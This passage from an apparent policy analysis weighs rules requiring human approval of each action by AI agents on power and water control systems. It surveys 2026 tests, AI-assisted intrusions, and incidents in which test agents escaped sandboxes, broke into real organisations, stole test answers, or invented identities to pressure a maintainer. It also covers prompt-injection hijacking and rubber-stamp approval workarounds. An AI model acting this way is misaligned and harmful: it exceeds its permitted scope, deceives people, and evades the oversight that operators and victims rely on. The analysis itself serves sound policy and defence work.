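A definition that requires the system to choose its response would also exclude Stuxnet and Industroyer, which is a serious gap if the rule is aimed at attackers. Suppose one intruder's AI agent studies a substation, picks ten breakers and opens them, while another intruder opens the same ten with a fixed script. A hospital loses power in both cases, but the definition covers only the first, because the script didn't choose which breakers to open.

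An attacker could also use the gap deliberately. An agent could plan the attack and write the list of breakers into a script that an ordinary timer starts an hour later. When the breakers open, the only software running is deterministic. To close the gap, the rule would have to treat a script's actions as the agent's own if the agent wrote the script and arranged for it to run.

For a utility's own systems the gap matters less, because engineers can test a fixed script in advance, as they do a relay's settings.

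Yazdinejad and colleagues want operators of systems that meet their definition to write down an "autonomy envelope", which lists permitted actions, equipment the system may never alter, time limits, and a safe state to fall back on. They do not propose a ban. They favour this form of standing approval because safe operation can require action faster than any person could approve it. A legislature could adopt their definition of an agent but reject their remedy.

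### Graded levels

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, sets out five levels for commercial nuclear activities:

- Level 0: the plant uses no AI.
- Level 1: AI helps with matters such as optimisation that would not affect safety, security or control.
- Level 2: AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets the recommendations and carries them out.
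- Level 3: AI makes decisions and conducts operations under human oversight.
- Level 4: AI is responsible for operation and control, without relying on human intervention or oversight.

The NRC calls the levels "notional" and notes that higher ones may need more regulatory scrutiny. According to its progress page, the NRC was still discussing regulatory considerations for AI across the nuclear sector at a public workshop in September 2026.

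The plan separates automation from autonomy. A reactor protection system acts when a measurement passes a defined limit, so it is automation. In an autonomous system, both the action and its timing result from training an algorithm on data. By that standard the relay, Stuxnet and Industroyer are all at Level 0. Yazdinejad and colleagues consider the technical method less important than who or what has the authority to decide. The two approaches could lead to different classifications of a hand-written program that compares several ways of restoring power and picks one, because it arguably has discretion but was not trained on data.

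An agent behind an approval gate does not fit the NRC's scale neatly. A person vets each action, as at Level 2, but the agent carries it out, as at Level 3. A rule that required "Level 2 or below" for consequential actions would force the operator to type each of those commands, which would be slower and might introduce typing errors.

Someone also has to assign the level. With the same software, the single-approval agent is at Level 3 if the supervisor stays to watch and at Level 4 if the supervisor goes home. The utility has an obvious reason to report Level 3. A regulator that licenses and inspects every plant, as the NRC does, could check the reported level, but an inspector who knows how to assess an AI agent may never visit a water works with 5,000 connections.

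*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) suggests that an outside body could certify an agent's level of autonomy. The paper defines five levels of increasing autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A developer would give the body a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would test the agent and issue a certificate.

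The proposed test begins with the agent working alone. If it reaches a set success rate, it is at Level 5, where the user only observes. If it doesn't, a user starts giving approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. The test would distinguish well between an agent that waits for approval and one that carries on if nobody answers, because only the second can finish alone.

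However, a certificate would be hard to keep valid because it applies to one set of tools in one environment, and the developer has to renew it when either changes. A utility might connect its agent to new equipment several times a year. The larger problem is that attackers won't apply for certificates, so levels can only help with operators and developers.

The same level number means different things on different scales. On the NRC's scale, Level 3 means that AI operates under human oversight. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it means that the agent leads and consults the user. On another scale, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it means that human and AI collaborate as equals. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the standard levels of driving automation as evidence that regulation can be based on a scale. That may be right, but a law would have to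 name one scale and reproduce its definitions.

### Why approval of each action is stricter

Under a per-action rule, a utility breaks the law if even one of the 40 switching operations lacks approval. If the law instead prohibits acting with "no meaningful" oversight, the utility breaks it only if human involvement in the whole job was absent or worthless. A utility whose supervisor studied 39 operations carefully, but whose agent performed the 40th alone, would violate the per-action rule and easily comply with the other.

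The phased agent probably fails the per-action rule as well, since the supervisor approved three phases but no individual operations. It would pass if the phase plan listed every operation in order and the agent followed it exactly, because approving the plan would then amount to approving the sequence of operations.

The per-action rule requires a human to approve every action, but it does not require careful review. A supervisor who clicks "approve" 40 times in two minutes satisfies the rule, though a court might well find that this fails the apparently looser requirement of meaningful oversight. A legislature that wants both protections therefore has to write both into the law.

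The per-action rule also restricts agents less than it sounds. At Feng and colleagues' Level 4, the second highest, the agent makes its own plan without asking for comments and contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. Such an agent could comply fully if it or a separate gate recognised every consequential action. Feng and colleagues list recognising such actions as an unsolved problem.

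### Approvers in name only

A utility that finds approvals slow has a reason to appoint someone who will approve every action. The rule's wording determines how easily the utility can evade it this way.

The activation test is probably the easiest to get around. The utility could program its agent to stop every hour until someone presses a button. The agent would then need further human intervention, even though the person pressing the button decides nothing. The definition from Yazdinejad and colleagues has a similar weakness because it excludes platforms that require confirmation. A system could therefore fall outside the definition even if the person confirms whatever the agent chooses.

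With graded levels, the utility could put someone in front of a screen and report Level 3. The test that Feng and colleagues propose would not necessarily expose this, because an agent that cannot finish until someone clicks would get a lower level, however carelessly that person clicks. They recognise that a Level 4 agent carries a similar risk to a Level 5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to complete a dangerous task. Their definition of a "user" also includes other AI agents, so a law that borrowed it would have to specify that the approver is human.

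A requirement for "meaningful" human approval is harder to satisfy with clicks alone, but the utility and the regulator could later dispute whether an approval was meaningful. The utility would produce the supervisor's job description, training records and screen layout, and the regulator would have to prove that the approval was not meaningful despite this evidence. A cautious regulator might bring only the most extreme cases.

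An operator can get around the per-action rule even with a model that only gives advice. If the model lists 40 commands and the operator types them in without reading them, a human has carried out every action. This arrangement is Level 2 on the NRC's scale only if the operator vets the recommendations.

A rule that requires human approval should also define it. The approver would need to have the system owner's authority, see the proposed action and the state of the plant, and be free to refuse. An inspector could check some of Directive 3000.09's requirements in advance: interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These conditions would not guarantee that a person thinks before approving, but they would rule out approval by simply pressing a button every hour.

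### The case for each wording

The best argument for the activation test is that an inspector can apply it from the logs without determining whether the software is "AI" or how it reached its decision. The test also covers fixed scripts. The drawback is that someone has to keep a list of exempt devices up to date as protection equipment changes.

The word "meaningful" suits the purpose California and New York have chosen. A developer assessing a model before release cannot know how each customer will supervise it, so a count of approvals would be of little use. An open-ended word also lets courts deal with workarounds that legislators did not foresee. It is much less useful to engineers, because nobody can program a control to allow an action only when oversight has been meaningful.

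Graded levels let a regulator set requirements according to the danger, with light ones for a system that forecasts maintenance and strict ones for a system that controls a reactor. They make the most sense in industries where a regulator already licenses each plant.

For a utility's own agents, the best starting point seems to be whether the system chooses its response, because this test separates agents from relays without a long list of exemptions. The rule could then require human approval for each listed command these agents send and set minimum conditions for the approver.

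The case for an autonomy test is weaker for attackers. An intruder who opens a hospital's circuit breaker directly does the same harm as one who has an AI agent do it, and an attacker's approval of each step protects nobody. A criminal law could prohibit both, whatever the degree of autonomy. Autonomy matters more for the duties of AI developers, because a model that can run an attack alone lets people launch attacks they could not carry out themselves.

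## What AI systems have done against industrial targets

In 2026 several organisations tested whether a model can run an attack alone. Other evidence comes from real intrusions, in which attackers handed part of the work to AI, and from accidents, in which agents under test broke into systems unrelated to the test. In no confirmed case has an AI system caused physical harm at a working plant. The cases differ a good deal in how much people decided and in how close the AI system came to the equipment, and the proposed rule depends on both.

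### Tests on simulated and laboratory plants

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent has to break into. One range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system and includes sections of ordinary IT. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could not complete it that month. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck on the IT sections, so its failure was little evidence of how well it can attack control systems.

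AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any model. The same version completed the institute's other range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that this attack would take a person 20 hours. On both ranges, people set the goal and the agent carried out the attack on its own. The plant in Cooling Tower was simulated, so no physical equipment moved.

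Ten attempts are too few to give a precise rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. For an attacker, though, even a modest rate may be enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

This assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. That is true on AISI's ranges, where nobody defends the network and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms, but it is probably false at a well-run utility. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real intruder would have to gain first. AISI concluded in April that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but AISI could not determine from its tests whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This is a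 concern for small water works, which often have little money or staff for security.

Later models are stronger on ordinary software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, describes giving the OpenAI model 226 challenges on real, off-the-shelf software and hardware. It solved 86 of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These were not industrial tests, but if ordinary IT is what stops a model from reaching a control system, as it was in April, then a model that gets better at attacking IT is also more likely to reach the control system.

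The security company Frenos tested only planning. It gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked for the steps towards a given objective. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell why the frontier models did so much worse. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in 36.2% of attempts. That figure matters for any duty on developers, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

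Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, tested AI models on real equipment in its isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective people set for them in eight scenarios. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They found their own way through unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment.

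Of all the tests, this one came closest to the conduct the rule describes. However, a laboratory has no customers, and moving equipment is easier than doing harm with it, since a real plant may have relays and safety instrumented systems to prevent that harm. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which found that a leading model could carry out without help every stage of an intrusion on a real network, argues for faster adoption of AI agents in both attack and defence.

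### A controller destroyed by accident

In September 2026 the security company Forescout described an experiment that unintentionally caused permanent physical damage. Forescout already had a working attack on one model of programmable logic controller (PLC), and asked Claude to adapt it to target a real PLC of a similar model from the same manufacturer.

A researcher worked with Claude throughout, steering it away from dead ends and correcting its mistakes. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in AI model fees. Most of that time went on a single obstacle specific to the device. After getting past it, Claude produced two working, harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes.

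Forescout then asked for a version that would let someone control the PLC remotely. Claude generated and tested a series of attempts, one of which permanently disabled the PLC.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the first part without AI in less time, for less money and with the PLC still working. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that AI already makes such attacks cheap. But it may understate what newer models can do, because the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic already had more capable models.

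It is better evidence about operators' own agents. Forescout considers an authorised agent taking the wrong action on a physical system a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack one. A utility's agent that tested changes on a live PLC could destroy it in the same way. The utility would then have to replace the hardware, because restoring the program from a backup would not repair it.

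Requiring human approval of each action might not have saved the PLC. The attempt that broke it was one of a series, and it was dangerous because of a detail of the device's memory. A person who did not know that detail could easily have approved it along with the others.

### Intruders who used AI

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people approved the main steps. Attackers who use AI have since come closer to industrial equipment, though not always on purpose.

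Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The industrial security company Dragos helped to investigate and analysed more than 350 files, most of them AI-written attack scripts. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the intruder, who had shown no earlier interest in control systems, asked Claude to gather information about the utility's internal network. Claude identified a server that connected the office network to the utility's operational technology (OT) and rated the server an important target, although nobody had given Claude any industrial context. Claude then tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the OT.

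A human intruder chose the victim and the general task, and Claude turned the intrusion towards the water system. It is unclear how many of Claude's steps the intruder approved. They were exchanging messages with Claude, so they could presumably have watched the attempt and stopped it.

The proposed rule would hardly touch this case, because the attempt had no physical effect. Computer-crime law fits better.

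The intruder's techniques were familiar, and Dragos did not find that AI had provided any new way of attacking industrial equipment. The model mainly saved time and supplied knowledge that the intruder seems to have lacked. Dragos also wrote that its investigations had not found attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that some public discussion had amplified fear and hype.

On 19 August 2026, the NSA announced a warning from five US agencies that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States (NSA, 2026). *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) lists energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing among the most targeted sectors. The targeted models include some safety controllers. The agencies believe that the attackers are studying particular plants and preparing to disrupt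 them later. They report that the attackers have both read data from controllers and written data to them, but they describe no resulting disruption.

In this case, people apparently chose the targets and AI wrote the tools. A definition based on discretion would therefore not cover an attack that ran one of these scripts, just as it does not cover Industroyer. Writing data to the controllers already counts as consequential under a test based on the type of command, but not yet under one based on harm.

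A campaign in July 2026 was much more autonomous. *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, reports that the attackers used a framework with up to eight AI agents, each with its own role, and attacked in 12 waves. They broke into government websites, and from there into a government email system, a nuclear safety regulator, an IT supplier and at least seven energy companies. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* appears to describe the same campaign. In November, Acronis' *BOSSAI* described a single operator who had used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

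These cases show that autonomous AI intrusion has already happened, but they do not show a physical attack. The July attackers took data and login details from the seven energy companies, and there is no report that they sent a command to any equipment. Stolen logins can be used in a later attack, and seven companies give attackers many possible starting points.

The attacks that disrupted American utilities in 2026 may have needed no AI. Attackers interfered with water and wastewater plants through PLCs that were exposed to the internet, most of which had default or weak passwords. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) connects AI with that summer's wave of attacks on utilities, but CBINEWS reports no evidence that AI played a part in the water attacks, which affected dozens of small towns. Changing the passwords would have helped those towns much more than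 a rule about AI.

That balance could shift. According to CBINEWS, John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group says that few people used to understand industrial control systems, which helped protect them, but that an agent can now supply the knowledge. Dragos saw a similar change in Monterrey.

### Agents that broke into real systems during tests

None of the following accidents involved industrial equipment, but they are relevant because the people in charge had not approved the break-ins. The rule is meant to prevent this situation, which also complicates liability.

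The largest incident began at OpenAI in July 2026. Its researchers were measuring how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had made the models less likely to refuse. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in software the environment relied on. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems and took the answers. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a rather narrow testing goal.

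People had chosen the test and its settings but made no decisions after that. The first recovered action dates from 9 July, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports 17,613 actions, too many for anyone to have approved one at a time. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

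When Hugging Face published that account on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion, but it did not know which model was involved and wrote of an attacker. Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own. To the victim, an accident had looked the same as an attack. A utility in that position would have to respond before it knew which part of the law applied.

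OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open. People had asked for an attack, but only on a fictional target.

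| Model | What it did | When signs suggested that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised this in all four runs, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code that 15 real systems ran, and got into a security company's systems | Considered the possibility, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
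| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the code would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic regards the three incidents as closer to a test setup failure than an alignment failure, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not want. It is cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but three uncontrolled cases are weak evidence of a trend.

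Whichever kind of failure it was, the incidents are evidence against letting an agent decide which actions are serious enough to need approval. An agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation will see no reason to ask for approval. This could easily happen at a utility, where an agent might rehearse switching operations on a simulated grid before doing so on the real one. If it lost track of which grid it was connected to, it could open real breakers as an experiment. A separate approval gate on the real control system would still stop the command.

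AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In late July the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had not told the agents to keep away from real people and organisations, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions.

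In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity and has found no real-world harm.

The maintainer's review served as an approval gate, and it worked, but the agent had treated the maintainer as another obstacle to get past. AISI observes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A person approving an agent's actions at a utility would often have only the agent's own description to go on, and so would be in a weaker position than a programmer who can read the code.

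OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its two actions, used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public, so that agent's misconduct made GPT-5.6 Sol's easier. OpenAI also disclosed that, in separate tests at Irregular, one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Deutscher (2026) reported in September that researchers had tied further attacks to OpenAI's agents.

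### How near this comes to an autonomous physical attack

In the attack that the rule addresses, an agent gets into a utility, crosses from its office network to its control system, and sends damaging commands, without a person choosing the steps. Agents have completed the first step at real energy companies, and the second and part of the third in a laboratory. Nobody is known to have used AI to carry out the whole attack at a working plant.

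The difficulty of the remaining part depends on the kind of damage. None of the tests showed an AI agent planning and carrying out sabotage as precise as Stuxnet's. Crude disruption is much easier. Forescout's PLC stopped working because of a mistake, and Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack can disrupt industrial systems because they are sensitive to unexpected traffic.

An agent built on a current model could probably disrupt a small plant with weak passwords and nobody watching the network. There is no good public evidence that it could do serious harm at a well-defended plant with independent safety systems.

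The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. The July attackers may have stopped at data because that was what they wanted. Victims also miss intrusions, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed theirs until it told them. If an AI-written script did stop a pump, investigators might find the script but never learn that an AI wrote it.

The evidence on operators' own agents is less direct. The agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were working on hacking tasks with some of their usual safeguards switched off. A utility would presumably not give its agent hacking tasks or switch off its safeguards, but it would give the agent an account on the system, which those agents had to break in to get.

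## Why approval of each action is proposed

An AI agent with an account on a utility's control system can send commands as easily as an operator can. The arguments for requiring a person to approve each action concern errors, speed, accountability, hijacked agents and ease of enforcement, and some are much stronger than others. Several of the best-known proposals, however, would require less than that.

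### Who asks for approval and who asks for oversight

The wording closest to the rule comes from a closed meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society discussed "red lines", things that AI systems should never do or be used for. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the organiser's account of the meeting, includes a proposal to deny advanced models direct access to critical infrastructure, so that AI "can recommend actions but can never execute them without human intervention". The proposal leaves unclear whether a person would have to type each command or could approve it and let the AI system send it. A summary table in the same document has a weaker version, which covers only control "without meaningful human intervention". The proposals had notable support at the meeting but not full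 consensus.

The meeting built on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed it since September 2025. It urges governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 but endorses none in particular. Its examples include bans on giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches and on the "uncontrolled release" of cyber agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The second example concerns attack tools, so it would not cover a utility's own agent. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up at all their workshops. AI control of infrastructure is not among them, although the London meeting treated it as a separate area. Support for a red line on AI control of infrastructure therefore seems narrower than support for red lines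 in those six areas.

An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, lists "operating critical infrastructure without human oversight" among the uses to prohibit. The article gives its authors' opinions, not the OECD's. It does not define oversight, so a person watching a screen with a stop button would probably count as oversight.

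The guidance on AI in operational technology, from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, favours a human in the loop, but only in a loose sense. Where an AI system changes control logic, the agencies suggest adding points at which a person steps in, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the state of the plant. The system could act alone between those points.

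In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in four other countries published guidance advising organisations to prevent AI agents from carrying out high-impact actions without prior human approval. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice for "high-impact or sensitive actions". This advice comes close to requiring approval of each action, but it is voluntary and written mainly for office IT. The examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records, none of which is a physical action.

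### Catching a mistake before it does damage

The simplest argument for approval is that a person can stop a wrong command before it takes effect. This matters most when nobody can undo the result, for example after over-chlorinated water has left the treatment plant.

A person's review is more useful when they know something the agent does not. For example, an operator may have just heard by phone that a repair crew is still working on a line. The OT guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. At the water works, an operator who doubts a low chlorine reading can test a sample by hand.

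A rough calculation shows why it makes sense to limit approval to consequential actions. Let *e* be the share of proposed commands that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong commands that the approver catches, *H* the harm that a wrong command would do, and *k* the cost of one review, including the delay. Approval is worthwhile when

*e* × *c* × *H* > *k*

Suppose one command in 500 is wrong, the approver catches half of the wrong ones, and each review costs $20. Catching one error then takes 1,000 reviews on average and costs $20,000, so approval is worth its cost for any type of command where an error would do more harm than that. If the agent improves until only one command in 5,000 is wrong, the threshold rises to $200,000. The case for approval therefore weakens as agents improve, except for actions where an error would do the most harm. The catch rate is the least certain of these numbers,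 since people who approve a long run of correct requests tend to stop checking.

### Slowing an agent down

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that where AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. If a person must approve each consequential action, an agent can act no faster than its approver. If each review takes two minutes, a malfunctioning agent can take at most 30 such actions in an hour, and the approver has 30 chances to notice that something is wrong.

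Approval does not limit the size of each action, however. A single approved instruction to the fleet of 80,000 home batteries would still change demand by 400 MW. Employing a person to slow software down is also expensive. The agent guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatic rate limits as well. Without requiring human approval, a limit of one chlorine increase every 24 hours at the water works would have given each change time to reach the far end of the network before the agent could make another.

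Waiting for approval can also do harm. At two minutes each, approvals for the 40 switching operations after a storm would add 80 minutes to the power cut. An agent's speed is therefore a good reason to limit the rate and extent of the changes it can make, but a fairly poor reason to have a person approve each one.

### Leaving someone accountable

The agent guidance describes a case in which several agents work together to approve payments or update records. One plans the task, another retrieves the information and a third carries out the action, and each has its own logs. When an error occurs, nobody can tell which agent caused it or who is responsible. If a person had to approve the final action, there would at least be a record of who approved it and when.

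Operators often lack such records. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that after an incident too many of them cannot work out what happened, when or why, and expects AI to make this much harder. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks and so benefits when operators worry about this problem.

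An approval record shows who agreed to a command, but not why the agent proposed it. To learn why, investigators need logs of the agent's inputs and outputs. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend keeping these logs in any case, and recording the AI system's actions under a different identity from human users' actions.

An organisation can also assign responsibility without requiring approvals. A utility could name a manager who answers for everything its agent does. That may be fairer than blaming a night-shift operator who had two minutes and a short summary to go on. If the operator had no realistic chance of spotting the problem, the approval mostly shifts blame to them from the people who chose and configured the agent. Accountability is therefore a reason to keep good records and define responsibilities clearly, but only a weak reason to require approval of every action.

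### Hijacked agents and misread instructions

Approval has a clearer advantage when the agent itself is the problem. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Attackers can also take over a tool that the agent uses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad rights over a company's finances and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking these actions.

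Participants at the London meeting were concerned about similar attacks on infrastructure. According to The Future Society, they argued that there are almost endless ways to word a request that gets past a language model's safeguards, so no safeguard inside the model can be completely reliable.

An approval gate outside the agent works even if the agent is untrustworthy. A hijacked agent can propose to open ten breakers, but they stay closed until a person agrees. But the person has to see the actual commands, because a hijacked agent could describe them falsely.

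Approval is also a good way to catch misunderstandings. Suppose a supervisor tells an agent to take a pump out of service, meaning after tonight's tank refill, and the agent proposes to stop it at noon. The supervisor will see the mistake at once because they know what they meant. A preset limit would not prevent it if stopping that pump at noon is normally harmless.

The agent guidance warns against checking an agent's rights only at start-up, because an attacker who takes over the agent later can rely on the old decision. Standing approval has the same weakness unless a person or a system checks each action again, and this is the best argument for approving each action instead. The guidance would also require a person to approve any request to delete logs, which would have stopped the patching agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider.

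Requiring approval of each action does not stop an attacker who has stolen the approver's login, or one who bypasses the agent and sends commands directly to a programmable logic controller.

### A line that an inspector can check

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that a red line has to be precise enough to test. It suggests identifying what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. Both "adequate oversight" and the article's own phrase, "without human oversight", leave a very wide grey area.

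Approval of each action is easier to check, because an inspector can compare two logs to confirm that an authorised person approved every listed command before the agent sent it. This works only if the law or the regulator has listed the commands, and the inspector cannot tell from the logs whether the approver thought about any of them. The London participants raised this second problem in connection with weapons, and expected that it would always be difficult to verify whether a human was merely "rubber-stamping" a model's decision.

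It is less clear whether governments would find such a line easier to agree on. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as the minimum that rival states can agree on, and point out that governments concluded treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War. Those treaties restrict weapons, though, while AI in infrastructure could make ordinary services cheaper and more reliable. The London participants thought some governments would resist strict limits because slow adoption could cost their economies a lot.

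### The comparison with nuclear launch

Human control over nuclear weapons is the best-known precedent. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists commitments from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and similar statements from India and Pakistan. In May 2026 the United States reaffirmed that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

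The Arms Control Association describes the consensus as broad but loose. The states have not agreed on definitions, and the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle. Russia has opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The precedent therefore shows that rival governments can endorse human control in principle, but not that they can agree on a limit that outsiders could verify.

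Human approval suits a nuclear launch because the decision is extremely rare and always grave. Even a hurried leader would also have minutes to decide, while a protective relay acts in a fraction of a second. Perhaps most importantly, if nobody approves a launch, nothing happens, which is nearly always the safer result.

Unlike the people who control nuclear weapons, utility operators send commands every day, and most of these commands have minor effects. Some cannot wait for approval, because doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a large power station fails and nobody approves a replacement source or a cut in demand, a blackout may spread. A small water works may also have only one person on duty at night, without the dedicated chain of command that a nuclear state has.

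Some infrastructure decisions, such as opening a dam's floodgates, cutting power to a district or restarting a reactor, resemble a launch because they are rare and serious and usually allow time for thought. The comparison is a good argument for human approval of these actions, but it has little bearing on a routine chlorine adjustment.

### Alternatives to approving each action

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose **standing approval within limits** for cyber defence, where waiting for a person could be too slow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend something similar for lower-risk work. An organisation starts an agent with little access, extends its autonomy as staff come to understand it, and reduces it again after failures. Other agents can check actions with moderate stakes, and a person has to approve only those with high stakes. This saves the approvers' attention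 for the cases that need it. Engineers can set the limits calmly in advance, but the limits cover only what they foresaw.

**A human veto** lets the agent act unless someone stops it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets standards for government use of technology, accepts either a human in the loop or a human on the loop for government agencies' own AI agents. It also expects agencies to give people a way to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. A veto lets work continue when no approver is free, which is valuable during a storm, but it is a poor safeguard against actions that staff could not notice and undo in time.

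**Keeping AI off control functions** is stricter than per-action approval, and both sets of government guidance lean towards it. The agent guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A waterworks that followed this literally would not let an agent set the chlorine dose, even with approval. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. Their example of monitoring an AI system is a maintenance tool that can read plant data but cannot change anything. One reason is that language models can make up plausible but false information. Another is that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

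The case for keeping AI out seems strong at a small works where an ordinary PLC already controls the dose well. It is weaker where an agent could do something that existing automation cannot, such as planning how to restore power after unusual storm damage. Excluding AI completely would also go against current practice. Lee reports that companies are moving AI into control loops under pressure from boards and investors, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms.

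Lee has different priorities, which are for operators to test AI as rigorously as any other control system, monitor their OT networks, and remain able to run without AI in case a supplier fails or withdraws a product. According to Dragos, industrial organisations with thorough monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Monitoring may not have caused the difference, since organisations that monitor well probably do other things well too. Lee's measures would be useful whichever form of approval a legislature chose.

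### Whether the rule binds only the law-abiding

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) object to an international ban on military AI agents that run cyberattacks by themselves, because an intruder willing to black out a hospital will not wait for approval. Offensive cyber tools are cheap, and their use is easy to deny. Governments can hardly verify a ban, because a state that discloses its methods of attack makes them useless. Leaked code also spreads in a way that nuclear material does not. A ban would therefore have little effect on rogue states and criminals, and might make defenders complacent.

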